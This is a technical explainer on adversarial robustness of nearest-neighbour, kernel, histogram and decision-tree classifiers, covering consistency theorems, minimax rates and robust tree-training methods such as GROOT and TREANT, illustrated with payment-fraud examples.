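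- The margin exponent α describes how rare uncertain labels are. The share of inputs with a probability within t of 1/2 is at most a constant times t^α.

If αβ is below 1, the worst-case added error grows as r^(β(1+α)/(β+1)). With β = 1/2 and α = 1, this is r^(2/3), so halving the attacker's budget reduces the added error by only 37%. If αβ is above 1, the added error is proportional to r. More training data cannot remove this error, because it remains even when the distribution is known.

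Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, object to using a single radius. A large r forces errors where classes are close together, while a small r gives up protection where they are far enough apart that a larger radius would add no errors. In the three-amount example, labelling payments of 2 and 3 differently allows a radius of only 0.5, but payments of 9 could have a radius of 3, because the nearest amount with another Bayes label is 6 away.

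### The neighbourhood optimal classifier

Their alternative, the neighbourhood optimal classifier, does not use a fixed r. It gives every input in the support, the region where data occur, its Bayes optimal label. Any other input gets the Bayes optimal label of the closest point in the support. In the three-amount example, the label changes at 2.5, halfway between 2 and 3, and at 6, halfway between 3 and 9.

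Each input x in the support has its own region of guaranteed robustness, Vₓ. This contains the inputs that are closer to x than to any point in the support with the other Bayes label or with two equally probable labels. If the closest such point is at distance D, Vₓ includes everything less than D/2 from x. (If the two labels are equally probable at x itself, Vₓ contains only x.)

The closest point in the support to any input in Vₓ must have x's label, so the classifier gives that label to the whole of Vₓ. The classifier's astuteness, measured with these regions instead of balls of radius r, therefore equals the Bayes optimal accuracy. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri also prove that no equally accurate classifier can enlarge the regions at every input. But an example adapted from Chowdhury and Urner, who proposed a similar ideal at the same time, shows that another classifier can do better at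 some inputs.

The data consist of four equally likely points. One accurate classifier has a flat boundary at height 1:

| Point | Label | ℓ2 radius, flat boundary | ℓ2 radius, neighbourhood optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0.9) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| (−1, 1.1) | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| (1, 0.9) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| (1, 2) | 1 | 1 | 0.55 |

At r = 0.1, both classifiers have an astuteness of 1, so the fixed-radius criterion cannot distinguish between them. On the right, the neighbourhood optimal classifier places the boundary halfway between the two points. This greatly increases the radius at (1, 0.9) but reduces it at (1, 2).

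### Accuracy or a guaranteed radius

For the payments of 2, 3 and 9, the two ideals compare as follows:

| | r-optimal, r = 1.5 | Neighbourhood optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 76% | 88% |
| Astuteness at r = 1.5 | 76% | 36% |
| Guaranteed radius at amount 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Guaranteed radius at amount 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Guaranteed radius at amount 9 | 1.5 | 3 |

The r-optimal classifier gives up accuracy by missing all of the fraud at amount 2, where the label it guarantees is usually wrong. It also guarantees a radius of only 1.5 at amount 9, because its definition does not specify the label between 4.5 and 7.5. A designer could increase that radius to 3 by putting the boundary at 6, without losing any astuteness.

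The neighbourhood optimal classifier does not guarantee a minimum robustness radius. If fraudsters can change an amount by up to 1.5, they can flip the label of every payment of 2 or 3. In the oscillating example, this classifier is the Bayes optimal classifier, so its astuteness at r = 0.1 is zero. A bank that expects frequent attacks and knows roughly what fraudsters can change should prefer the r-optimal classifier. If most payments arrive unaltered, the 12 points of accuracy may matter more.

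The neighbourhood regions are also hard to use in testing. Chowdhury and Urner note that this robustness depends on the unknown Bayes optimal classifier, so an analyst can't compute it directly from a sample. They instead draw a ball around each training point, with a radius of up to half the distance to the nearest point with another label. When labels are noisy, a single mislabelled neighbour can shrink that ball to almost nothing.

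### Learning the neighbourhood optimal classifier

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri call a learning method neighbourhood consistent if its astuteness on slightly reduced versions of the regions Vₓ approaches the Bayes optimal accuracy as the amount of data grows. The reduced region around x contains the inputs whose distance to x is less than κ times their distance to the opposing points, and this convergence must hold for every κ below 1.

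For k-nearest neighbours with n training points, the method is neighbourhood consistent for every distribution exactly when k/n approaches 0 and k grows faster than log n. For ordinary accuracy, k can grow as slowly as one likes. Robustness requires faster growth because the classifier must be right throughout a region. The chance that noisy labels outvote the correct ones among k neighbours falls exponentially with k, but more data create more groups of neighbours where this could happen. If k grows only as fast as log n, some group near a typical input may still give the wrong answer. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that this happens in the example where the probability of a positive label at x is x.

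This approach keeps every training point, because the other neighbours outvote the noisy ones when k is large enough. It also works for kernel classifiers, in which every training point votes with a weight that falls with distance. The weight must fall faster than any power of the distance, and the kernel's width must shrink slowly enough as the training set grows.

Histogram classifiers can fail however much data they have. Some of their boxes lie entirely outside the support and never contain a training point, so the labels of those boxes are arbitrary, even when the boxes overlap with Vₓ. The general theorem also requires that the weights do not depend on the training labels, which excludes ordinary decision trees because they use the labels to choose their splits.

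Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri tested two kernel classifiers on synthetic circles with 20% of labels flipped, so the best possible accuracy was 0.8. With exponentially falling weights, astuteness approached 0.8 for κ = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, though more slowly for larger κ. With polynomially falling weights, which violate the theorem's conditions, accuracy was still good but astuteness fell as κ increased. Each result is an average over only three trials of 20 test points.

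## When learning methods reach the most robust classifier

The data distribution defines both ideals, but a learning method has only training data. Statisticians call a method consistent if its accuracy approaches that of the Bayes optimal classifier as the training set grows. Consistency does not guarantee robustness, and some accurate methods become less robust with more data.

### Nearest neighbours with a fixed k

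Suppose payment amounts are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and 10% of payments are fraudulent whatever the amount. The Bayes optimal classifier labels every payment legitimate, so it is right 90% of the time and no attack can change its output. A 1-NN classifier with 1,000 stored payments has about 100 fraudulent ones, each surrounded by a small region where the classifier outputs "fraudulent". On average, the closest fraudulent payment is 0.05 from a new input. With 10,000 stored payments, this distance falls to 0.005. The accuracy of 1-NN stays at about 82% as the number of stored payments grows, but an attacker can change its output with smaller and smaller changes to the input.

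With a larger fixed k, the problem still appears once the dataset is large enough. With k = 3, the label is "fraudulent" wherever at least two of the three nearest payments are fraudulent. This is true of 2.8% of groups of three adjacent payments, or about 28 groups among 1,000 payments. With k = 25, fraudulent payments are the majority in only about one in 6 million groups of 25. A set of 1,000 payments almost certainly contains no such group, but a set of 60 million contains about ten on average.

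Wang and colleagues proved in 2018 that a fixed k always fails in this way where labels are noisy. Their theorem applies at any input x where the data have a density, both labels are possible, and the label probabilities change continuously around x. As the training set grows, the robustness radius of k-NN at x tends to zero. The proof has three steps:

1. Choose m separate balls, all within a small distance ε of x. With enough data, each ball contains at least k training points, so the k nearest neighbours of its centre lie inside it.
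2. Let q be the lowest probability of a positive label in any of the balls. The k neighbours of a given centre are all positive with probability at least q^k. The chance that this happens in none of the balls is at most (1 − q^k)^m, which approaches zero as m grows. The same argument works for negative labels.
3. There are therefore almost certainly two centres within ε of x with different predictions. At least one of these differs from the prediction at x, so the radius at x is at most ε.

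This argument fails in regions where one label is certain, because q is 0 for the other label. Wang and colleagues show that k-NN with a fixed k is astute in the interior of these regions.

### How fast k has to grow

To be robust as well as accurate at x, k-NN has to be right at every input within r of x. Wang and colleagues show that this is possible if k is at least of the order of

√(d n log n) / Δ,

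where d is the number of features and n the number of training points. When k is this large, the average label in every ball that contains k training points is close to its expected value, with high probability for all balls at once. The classifier then outputs the Bayes optimal label wherever the probability of a positive label differs from 1/2 by more than Δ throughout the neighbourhood that supplies the k votes. As n grows, both Δ and k/n can shrink to zero, so k-NN becomes robust wherever the Bayes optimal classifier is.

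For 10,000 training points with ten features and Δ = 0.1, √(d n log n)/Δ is about 9,600, which is almost the whole training set even before including the theorem's unknown constant. Wang and colleagues say that such a k is too large to use in practice and leave open whether it is necessary.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's 2021 result on neighbourhood consistency suggests that it is not, because k only has to grow faster than log n there. Their target is different, but the two targets overlap. An input clearly on one side of the Bayes optimal boundary lies in the guaranteed regions of many nearby data points, so a neighbourhood-consistent method must eventually label it correctly.

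If so, tuning k for accuracy may be enough. *Predictive Power of Nearest Neighbors Algorithm under Random Perturbation* (Xing, Song and Cheng, 2020) finds that the most accurate k grows as n^(4/(d+4)) when label probabilities are smooth. In the example with ten features, n^(4/(d+4)) is about 14. Any positive power of n eventually outgrows log n, so this choice of k satisfies the 2021 condition.

### The definition of r-consistency

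Matching the Bayes optimal classifier is not always enough, since its own astuteness can be zero, as in the earlier oscillating example. In 2020, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri therefore used the astuteness of the r-optimal classifier as the target. If A*ᵣ is this highest possible astuteness and f is the learned classifier, the method is r-consistent if the following holds for every distribution and all small positive ε, δ and γ. Once the training set is large enough,

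ast(f, r − γ) ≥ A*ᵣ − ε

with probability at least 1 − δ.

The definition reduces the radius by γ because a learner cannot tell exactly where a class ends from a finite sample. For example, suppose legitimate payments go up to 4, fraudulent ones start at 6, and r = 1. Only a boundary at exactly 5 gives every payment a radius of at least 1. If the largest legitimate payment in the sample is 3.98 and the smallest fraudulent one is 6.1, 1-NN puts the boundary at 5.04, and a fraudulent payment of 6 has a radius of only 0.96. More data will bring the boundary closer to 5 but may never put it exactly there.

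### A condition for separated classes

The simplest case is an r-separated distribution, in which differently labelled inputs are more than 2r apart, so the highest possible astuteness is 1. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri study methods in which each training point xᵢ votes on an input x with weight wᵢ(x). The weights add up to 1 and may depend on the training points' positions, but not on their labels. In k-NN, each of the k nearest points has weight 1/k and the others have weight 0.

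Stone's theorem, from 1977, gives conditions under which such a method is consistent. The main one is that training points far from the input lose their influence. For a random input X and every distance a > 0,

E[ Σ wᵢ(X) · 1(‖xᵢ − X‖ > a) ] → 0,

where 1(·) is 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri require this to hold at the worst point of a ball around X, and not only at X itself. For all 0 < a < b,

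E[ max over x′ within a of X of Σ wᵢ(x′) · 1(‖xᵢ − x′‖ > b) ] → 0.

(Strictly, this is a supremum, which need not be attained.)

To see why this is enough, take a positive input X and an altered input x′ less than r away. Every negative training point is more than 2r from X, so it is more than r from x′. If the points more than r from x′ hold less than half the weight, then so do the negative points, and the classifier labels x′ positive.

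Stone's theorem has two other conditions, which Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri can drop. One is a technical bound on the weights. The other requires the largest weight to approach zero, so that each prediction averages over many labels. This averaging cancels label noise, which is absent when the classes are separated.

Nearest neighbours satisfy the new condition whenever k/n approaches 0. Even k = 1 works, although it has no robustness when labels are noisy. The proof covers almost all of the data with small balls that each eventually contain more than k training points. An altered input within distance a of one of these balls then has k training points within a distance only slightly greater than a, so its k nearest neighbours are all within distance b.

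Kernel classifiers satisfy the condition if their width h approaches 0 and their weights fall faster than any power of the distance. Suppose a third of payments are legitimate, all with an amount of 0, and the rest are fraudulent with an amount of 2. An attacker raises a legitimate payment to 0.9. If h = 0.1, the stored legitimate payments are now 9 widths away and the fraudulent ones 11. Two kernels give different results:

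- With the weight e^(−t²) at a distance of t widths, each fraudulent payment has only e^(−40) times the weight of a legitimate one. The label stays "legitimate".
- With the weight 1/(1 + t²), each fraudulent payment has 67% of the weight of a legitimate one. There are twice as many, so the label changes to "fraudulent".

Reducing h does not help the second kernel, because the ratio remains about 67%. But this kernel labels every unaltered payment correctly once h is small.

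Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri give a different example of a kernel they call consistent but not robust. Its weight stops falling beyond a short distance. 90% of the data are positive and lie at +1, while the other 10% are negative and lie at −1. Distant points still get about 96% of the weight of points at the input itself, so the positive points win the vote even at −1. This classifier therefore isn't consistent either, so the example does not show what they intended.

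### An empty cell in a histogram

Histogram classifiers are consistent but do not meet the new condition. They start with one cell containing all the data and split any cell with too many training points into equal parts. Each cell takes the majority label of its points. Empty cells take a default label, here negative.

Suppose positive inputs are uniform between 0 and 0.25, and negative inputs are uniform between 0.5 and 1. The classes are 0.25 apart, so the distribution is r-separated at r = 0.1. The histogram first splits the range at 0.5, then splits the left half at 0.25. No training point ever falls between 0.25 and 0.5, so the algorithm never splits that cell and its label remains negative.

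An attacker can therefore move any positive input above 0.15 into the empty cell, which affects 40% of positive inputs. If the two classes are equally common, astuteness at r = 0.1 is 0.8, although accuracy approaches 1. (Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri report the figure of 0.8 but do not state that the classes are equally common.)

Changing the default label to positive does not solve the problem, because negative inputs between 0.5 and 0.6 would then be vulnerable and astuteness would be 0.9. By contrast, 1-NN places its boundary close to 0.375, halfway between the classes, and its astuteness approaches 1.

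### After adversarial pruning

When classes overlap, adversarial pruning can separate them. Yang and colleagues had conjectured that pruning leads to the r-optimal classifier. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that pruning followed by k-NN is r-consistent for every distribution, provided that k/n approaches 0. The same is true of pruning followed by a kernel classifier that meets the two conditions above.

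The first step of the proof concerns the training data. The points left after pruning are separated, so the learned classifier is correct and robust at almost all of them, at a radius slightly below r. Pruning keeps at least as large a share of the original training set as any classifier can classify correctly and robustly at radius r. The r-optimal classifier's astuteness on a large sample is close to A*ᵣ, so the learned classifier's adversarial accuracy on the training data is at least about A*ᵣ.

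The proof then extends this to new inputs by covering the data with small balls of radius γ. If the classifier has a robustness radius of at least r at one point in a ball, it has a robustness radius of at least r − 2γ throughout that ball. With enough training data, the share of training points in each ball is close to the ball's true probability.

This step may need an enormous amount of data. With d features between 0 and 1, covering the whole input space with ℓ∞ balls of radius 0.05 takes 10^d balls. The theorem therefore guarantees little for realistic training sets with many features, unless the data occupy a small part of the space.

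Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri tested both classifiers on half-moon data, which consist of two interleaved half-circles. Without noise, the classes were already r-separated at r = 0.1, and the attacker had an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. With noise, they pruned the training data at r = 0.1 and used a budget of 0.09. As the training set grew, astuteness on the test data approached these values:

| Data | 1-NN | Histogram |
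|---|---|---|
| No noise, no pruning | 1 | 0.5 |
| Noise, with pruning | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The histogram's result of 0.5 is worse than in the one-feature example because its cells shrink as the training set grows. Eventually, almost every positive input has an empty cell within the attacker's reach, while negative inputs benefit because empty cells are labelled negative by default. The histogram did better on the noisy data, perhaps because noise spreads the training points over more cells. The paper doesn't give the highest possible astuteness on the noisy data, so it is unclear whether 0.8 is close to optimal.

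They conclude that training algorithms are mostly responsible for adversarial examples in non-parametric classifiers. The conclusion is convincing for separated data, where 1-NN succeeds and the histogram fails. But when classes overlap, even the r-optimal classifier has astuteness below 1, and no training algorithm can do better.

### No theorem for trees and forests

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri did not prove r-consistency for decision trees or random forests, with or without pruning. Their theorems do not cover ordinary trees because the splits depend on the labels, as was also the case for neighbourhood consistency. No one seems to have published such a proof since.

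Recent theory for trees concerns ordinary consistency. *Large Scale Prediction with Decision Trees* (2021) proves that, under assumptions about the data, random forests are consistent if tree depth grows with the number of training points n while the number of leaves stays small relative to n. For example, a forest that considers one random feature at each split is consistent at depth ½ log₂ n, which is about 10 for a million training points. *Consistency of Honest Decision Trees and Random Forests* (2026) studies honest trees, which choose their splits with one part of the data and set their leaf predictions with another.

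The histogram shows why such results do not imply robustness. Honest trees come closer to meeting the requirement that weights be independent of labels, because the labels used for prediction in a leaf are not used to choose the splits. But a proof would also have to show that the training points in a leaf are close to every input in it that an attacker can reach, even where no data occur. Nothing guarantees this for an ordinary tree, since its leaves can extend far beyond the data.

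### The cost of an attack with limited data

These theorems describe the limit as the amount of data grows. To compare methods at a given sample size n, statisticians use the minimax rate, which is the smallest error that any method can guarantee for the worst distribution in a class, up to a constant factor. Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive this rate in their work on smoothness and margins.

They measure error by adversarial excess risk, Eᵣ(f). This is the probability that an attacker with budget r can make f err, minus the error of the Bayes optimal classifier without an attack. At r = 0 it is the ordinary excess risk, E₀(f). If Bᵣ(f) is the probability that an input lies within r of an input with a different predicted label, then for every classifier and distribution,

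½ [E₀(f) + Bᵣ(f)] ≤ Eᵣ(f) ≤ E₀(f) + Bᵣ(f).

The proof treats each input separately. If f outputs only one label within r of the input, the attacker cannot change the output, so only the ordinary excess remains. If f outputs both labels within r, the attacker can always cause an error. The Bayes optimal classifier errs there at most half the time, so the excess is between 1/2 and 1.

In the earlier example where inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and the probability of a positive label at x is x, the Bayes optimal classifier has no ordinary excess risk. At r = 0.1, a fifth of inputs lie within r of its boundary, so the lower and upper bounds are 0.1 and 0.2. The actual excess risk under attack is r + r², or 0.11.

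The minimax rate depends on the smoothness β and the margin exponent α introduced earlier. If αβ is below 1 and β is the same for every feature, the rate is

n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)) + r^(β(1+α)/(β+1)).

The first term is the error due to limited data, and the second is the unavoidable error due to the attack described earlier. For β = 1 and α = 0.5, they are n^(−1.5/(2+d)) and r^0.75. Halving the first term takes four times as much data with one feature, but 256 times as much with ten. Halving r reduces the second term by 41%.

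If smoothness differs between features, the first term depends on an average of the β values, but the second depends only on the lowest. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the data density is bounded away from zero throughout the input space, which excludes gaps like the one that made the histogram fail.

### Where the exponent 0.75 comes from

The worst distributions have label probabilities that cross 1/2 many times. Consider an interval of width h in which the probability of a positive label is about h above 1/2 on one side and about h below it on the other. A classifier has two options:

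- It can ignore the change and give the whole interval one label. This mislabels a region of width about h, where each error adds about h to the excess risk, for a total of about h².
- It can follow the change and place a boundary in the interval. Inputs within r of that boundary are then vulnerable, at a cost of about r.

The two losses are equal when h = √r. With α = 0.5, the distribution can contain about 1/√h = r^(−0.25) such intervals. Each adds a loss of r, so the total is about r^0.75. For example, if r = 0.0001, there are about ten intervals of width 0.01, and the total loss is about 0.001, ten times the loss from a single boundary.

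Zhang and colleagues achieve the minimax rate by dividing the input space into boxes and fitting a polynomial to the labels in each. Their method, ALPHA, sets the box size by measuring adversarial error on held-out data, so it does not require the value of β. Stronger attacks generally require larger boxes, which make the boundary smoother.

The researchers compared ALPHA with other defences on breast-cancer data with 569 cases and three features, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. All methods were trained for an attack budget of 0.08. Averaged over attack budgets from 0 to 0.08, ALPHA had a test error of 6.4%, compared with 8.9% for k-NN with adversarial pruning and 9.6% for the 2018 defence by Wang and colleagues. They used one small dataset and were testing their own method, but the result illustrates that an r-consistent method need not be the best choice when data are limited.

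### The trade-off with accuracy

Ignoring small changes in the label probabilities makes a classifier more robust but less accurate. Zhang and colleagues therefore ask how low the adversarial excess risk can be if the ordinary excess risk may not exceed a limit ε. For β = 1 and α = 0.5, the attack adds:

- r^0.5 if ε is below r^1.5
- r · ε^(−1/3) if ε is between r^1.5 and r^0.75
- r^0.75 if ε is above r^0.75.

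At r = 0.01, ignoring constants and the cost of limited data, this gives:

| Permitted ordinary excess risk | Cost of the attack |
|---|---|
| 0.001 or less | 0.1 |
| 0.008 | 0.05 |
| 0.032 or more | 0.032 |

Accepting up to three percentage points more ordinary error can therefore reduce the damage from the attack by about two thirds. Accepting more than that does not improve the rate.

For a range of attack budgets, no method can achieve the best rates for both accuracy and robustness. With one feature, n training points and an attack budget of r = n^(−1/2), the best rate for robustness is n^(−3/8), but a method with the best rate for accuracy can achieve a robustness rate of only n^(−1/3). These two robustness rates differ by a factor of n^(1/24), which is about 1.8 at a million training points, so the conflict in this case is small at realistic sample sizes.

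### Attacks chosen without looking at the classifier

Xing and colleagues had earlier found a much smaller effect on the error. With β = 1 and α = 0.5, their rate for a change of size r is r^1.5 instead of r^0.75, or 0.001 instead of 0.032 at r = 0.01. But they mainly study random changes, which move an input a distance r in a random direction. They also analyse a non-random attack, which according to Zhang and colleagues depends on the true label probabilities and not on the learned classifier. Xing and colleagues find that this attack increases the error only by a constant factor compared with random changes.

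The difference arises near the boundary, where labels are almost evenly split. Suppose again that the probability of a positive label at x is x, and that the classifier's boundary is at 1/2. An attack fixed in advance moves every input at 0.52 to 0.48. This changes the predicted label from positive to negative, so accuracy on these inputs falls only slightly, from 52% to 48%.

A worst-case attacker knows the true label of each input. If the label is positive, the attacker moves the input to 0.48, and if it is negative, the attacker leaves the input at 0.52. The classifier is now always wrong, which costs 0.52. Over the whole distribution, the costs at r = 0.1 are:

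| Type of change | Added error |
|---|---|
| Random direction | 0.01 |
| Always towards the boundary | 0.02 |
| Worst case for each labelled input | 0.11 |

The first two terms grow with r², while the third is r + r². Results for random or prescribed changes can therefore greatly underestimate the damage from an attacker who adapts to the classifier. These results also give little reason to expect that adding noise to the training data will help. Xing and colleagues prove that for small random changes, k-NN trained on noisy copies of the data has asymptotically the same excess error as ordinary k-NN.

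## Training decision trees and forests to resist attack

Even after adversarial pruning, a tree can put a threshold right next to a training point, because the usual measures of split quality don't account for the width of the gap between the points on either side. Robust training methods therefore change how the tree chooses its splits or labels its leaves.

### Choosing one split

An ordinary tree uses the split whose two sides have the lowest average Gini impurity, weighted by the number of payments on each side. If a share p of the payments in a group is fraudulent, the group's impurity is 1 − p² − (1 − p)². This is 0 if all payments have the same label and 0.5 if the group is evenly mixed.

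*Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* introduced robust splitting, which assumes an attacker can change every feature by up to ε. Any training point within ε of a split's threshold could then fall on either side. The algorithm scores each split by the highest impurity the attacker can cause by choosing sides for these points, and picks the split with the lowest score.

For example, suppose a node holds eight payments:

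| Label | Payments (amount, frequency) |
|---|---|
| Legitimate | (3.0, 2), (4.7, 1), (4.8, 2), (4.9, 8) |
| Fraudulent | (5.1, 7), (5.2, 9), (5.3, 8), (7.0, 9) |

Splitting at an amount of 5 separates the classes perfectly, so the impurity is 0. Splitting at a frequency of 4.5 puts three legitimate payments on one side, and one legitimate payment and four frauds on the other. The mixed side has an impurity of 0.32 and holds five of the eight payments, so the weighted average impurity is 0.2. An ordinary tree splits on amount because that gives the lower impurity.

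Now suppose ε = 0.5. Six of the eight payments are within 0.5 of the amount threshold. The attacker can move two legitimate payments and two frauds across it, which leaves two of each on both sides. The impurity is then 0.5, no better than without a split. No payment is within 0.5 of the frequency threshold, so the impurity of that split stays at 0.2, and the robust tree uses it.

The robust tree classifies seven of the eight payments correctly, and an attacker cannot change any of those seven labels. The ordinary tree classifies all eight correctly, but an attacker can change the label of any payment except those with amounts of 3.0 and 7.0.

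### Finding the worst assignment

Six movable points can be divided between the two sides in 64 ways, and each further point doubles that number. Gini impurity, however, depends only on how many points of each class are on each side. The split becomes worse as the share of one class's points on the left gets closer to the other class's share, and the same is true for information gain, another common splitting measure. The original algorithm therefore looks for the assignment that makes these shares most equal. It goes through the movable points at every threshold, so its running time for one split grows with the square of the number of training points.

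The worst assignment is harder to find for boosted trees, because points with the same label can affect the loss by different amounts. The problem is NP-hard in general, so for these trees the algorithm checks only four cases: every point stays put, all movable points go left, all go right, or they all switch sides. For the amount split above, these cases would give impurities of 0, 0.43, 0.43 and 0.375. The highest, 0.43, is below the true worst case of 0.5, but the tree would still choose the frequency split.

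Vos and Verwer's algorithm GROOT, from *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, replaces the search with a formula. Let N₀ and N₁ be the numbers of legitimate and fraudulent payments at the node, and L₀ and L₁ the numbers that the attacker cannot move from the left side. If the attacker puts y movable legitimate payments and x movable frauds on the left, the impurity is highest when

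(L₀ + y)/N₀ = (L₁ + x)/N₁.

In the example, this gives (1 + y)/4 = x/4, so x = y + 1. The current assignment is x = 0 and y = 3, and GROOT picks the closest solution, x = 2 and y = 1, which is the swap described above. The calculation takes the same time however many points are movable.

GROOT's formula can miss the worst case when the closest solution uses more points than the attacker can move, because GROOT then cuts each number back to its limit. Suppose a node has ten legitimate payments, all movable and on the left, and ten frauds, of which five are fixed on the left, four are fixed on the right and one is movable on the right. The worst assignment has six legitimate payments and six frauds on the left, with an impurity of 0.5. GROOT leaves seven or eight legitimate payments on the left, depending on rounding, which gives an impurity of 0.49 or 0.48, slightly below the worst case.

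GROOT also tries more thresholds than an ordinary tree. For a payment at 3.3 with ε = 0.2, it tries 3.1, 3.3 and 3.5, because the attacker can move the payment across a threshold only if the threshold lies between the outer two. After choosing a split, it trains each branch on the payments that land there after the attacker's moves. Even so, its running time grows as n log n for n training points, as it does for an ordinary tree. Categorical features are slower than numerical ones, since GROOT tries every way of dividing the categories into two groups.

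### How much robust splitting helps

*Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* compares ordinary and robust trees on several datasets. The table shows the results for which the researchers could compute the exact average ℓ∞ distance to the closest adversarial example. Features are scaled from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, robust | Distance, ordinary | Distance, robust |
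|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast-cancer | Single tree | 94.2% | 94.8% | 0.173 | 0.463 |
| Diabetes | Single tree | 74.7% | 68.8% | 0.060 | 0.203 |
| Ionosphere | Single tree | 92.9% | 98.6% | 0.096 | 0.358 |
| Breast-cancer | Boosted, 4 trees | 96.4% | 97.8% | 0.201 | 0.406 |
| Diabetes | Boosted, 20 trees | 77.3% | 78.6% | 0.047 | 0.114 |
| Cod-RNA | Boosted, 80 trees | 96.5% | 88.0% | 0.034 | 0.054 |
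| Ijcnn | Boosted, 60 trees | 98.0% | 95.9% | 0.031 | 0.037 |
| MNIST, 2 and 6 | Boosted, 1,000 trees | 99.8% | 99.7% | 0.064 | 0.315 |

The average distance increased on every dataset. On the digits it grew almost fivefold with little loss of accuracy, but on Cod-RNA it grew by 59% while the error rate more than tripled. The averages include only inputs that the model classifies correctly, so they do not reflect the lost accuracy. Accuracy rose on ionosphere, but the gain was only four of the 70 test examples, which is weak evidence that robust splitting improves accuracy.

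On the digits, a black-box attack produced average distances of 0.168 for the ordinary model and 0.406 for the robust one. By this measure, robust splitting improved robustness by a factor of 2.4, but the true factor was 4.9.

Kantchelian and colleagues' adversarial boosting had reduced the ℓ∞ distance on the same two digits. The researchers suggest that this is because boosting never revises earlier trees, so the first trees, which were trained on few adversarial examples, remain easy to fool. Robust splitting, by contrast, applies from the first tree onwards. Shallower trees were not a substitute for it. On the full MNIST data, ordinary boosted models were much less robust than those trained with robust splitting at every depth and number of trees tested.

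### Attackers who can change some features more than others

The methods above assume that an attacker can change every feature by up to the same amount, which is rarely true of tabular data. A tree trained under this assumption may reject a useful split on a feature that no attacker can alter, such as the age of an account, or rely on a feature that attackers can easily alter.

In the example with eight payments, suppose only fraudsters attack. They can lower the amount by at most 0.5, but they can spread payments over several accounts to lower the frequency by 5. Every fraud can then cross the frequency threshold, so the worst-case impurity of that split rises from 0.2 to 0.5. The amount split is now better, with a worst-case impurity of only 0.43, because the legitimate payments stay where they are.

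GROOT accepts a separate limit for each feature and direction, and lets the user specify that only one class attacks. Another setting, ρ, is the share of movable points that actually move. Suppose ε is again 0.5 for both features, only fraudsters attack, and ρ is a third. One of the three movable frauds then crosses the amount threshold, and the amount split scores 0.2, the same as the frequency split. A defender who expects fewer attacks than this would split on amount and gain accuracy on unaltered payments.

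*Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* applies the same idea to random forests and boosted trees. An analyst who knows the application rates how hard it is for an attacker to raise or lower each feature. The training algorithm turns these ratings into a range of allowed changes for each feature, and uses the ranges to decide which points an attacker could move across a threshold. The trees' robustness depends on the accuracy of the ratings, because an attacker who finds an easier way to change a feature can change it more than the training assumed.

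TREANT, by Calzavara and colleagues (2020), describes the attacker with rules. For example, a rule might allow anyone with a payment above 5 to lower the amount by 1, using 2 units of the attacker's budget. An attacker with a budget of 4 could apply this rule twice, if the amount is still above 5 after the first time. TREANT chooses splits by the loss after the attack, usually the squared error, instead of by impurity. It runs a solver for every split and lists all possible attacks in advance, and the number of attacks can grow exponentially with the number of rules.

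*Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* compares these methods on 14 datasets, using single trees of depth 4 and ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.1. Average adversarial accuracy was 76.9% for GROOT, 76.6% for TREANT, 74.9% for robust splitting with the four-case shortcut, and 55.9% for ordinary trees. GROOT was about 100 times faster than TREANT on average. All attackers had the same budget for every feature, so the comparison does not measure the benefit of TREANT's rules. After poor results in preliminary tests, Vos and Verwer also modified TREANT to apply each rule only once per feature.

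The averages include some failures. On sonar, a dataset with two classes and 60 features, adversarial accuracy was 50.0% for TREANT, 43.2% for GROOT and 33.6% for the four-case shortcut. A classifier that always predicts the more common class would have scored at least 50%.

### Looking beyond one split

A low worst-case impurity does not guarantee a low error under attack. In the impurity calculation, the attacker moves the training points before the tree labels its leaves, but a real attacker moves inputs after the labels are fixed and can choose the best move for each input separately. In the eight-payment example, the amount split has a worst-case impurity of 0.5, the same as no split, but an attacker can get six payments misclassified, while a constant classifier gets four wrong.

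Guo and colleagues (2022) therefore choose splits by the adversarial 0/1 loss, which counts the training points that are already wrong or that an attacker can move to a leaf with the wrong label. The amount split has a loss of 6, no split has 4, and the frequency split has 1. The algorithm can update these counts as it moves the threshold through the sorted data, so it doesn't need to search over assignments.

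But this method still builds the tree greedily, one split at a time. Suppose there are legitimate payments at (0, 0) and (10, 10) and fraudulent ones at (0, 10) and (10, 0). Splitting either feature at 5 leaves one legitimate and one fraudulent payment on each side. This reduces neither the number of errors nor the impurity, so a greedy algorithm would not favour it. Yet a tree that splits at 5 on both features classifies all four payments correctly, with a robustness radius of 5 at each.

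*Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* avoids this problem by choosing all splits and leaf labels together. For a given tree, an attacker succeeds on a training point exactly when the point can reach at least one leaf with the wrong label. Training can therefore be written as a single minimisation:

minimise e₁ + … + eₙ,

where eᵢ must be 1 if point i can reach a wrong leaf and may be 0 otherwise. The other variables describe the feature and threshold at each node, the label of each leaf, and the branches that each point can take. A point within ε of a threshold can take both branches.

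An integer-programming solver or a MaxSAT solver can solve this problem. A MaxSAT solver looks for true-or-false values that satisfy all the required conditions and as many optional ones as possible. Here the optional conditions are that each eᵢ equals 0. If the solver finishes, no tree of the same size has a higher adversarial accuracy on the training data than the one it returns, but the search can take exponential time. In the experiments, the greedy methods were close to optimal, so cases like the one with four payments seem uncommon in practice.

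Growing a tree deeper can also make it less robust. Suppose the robust tree for the eight payments splits again, at an amount of 5, on the side with one legitimate payment and four frauds. Its accuracy rises from 7/8 to 8/8, but its adversarial accuracy falls to 4/8 because the attacker can now move the legitimate payment and three of the frauds across the new threshold. TREANT prevents this with a condition called attack invariance, which may explain TREANT's higher score on some datasets.

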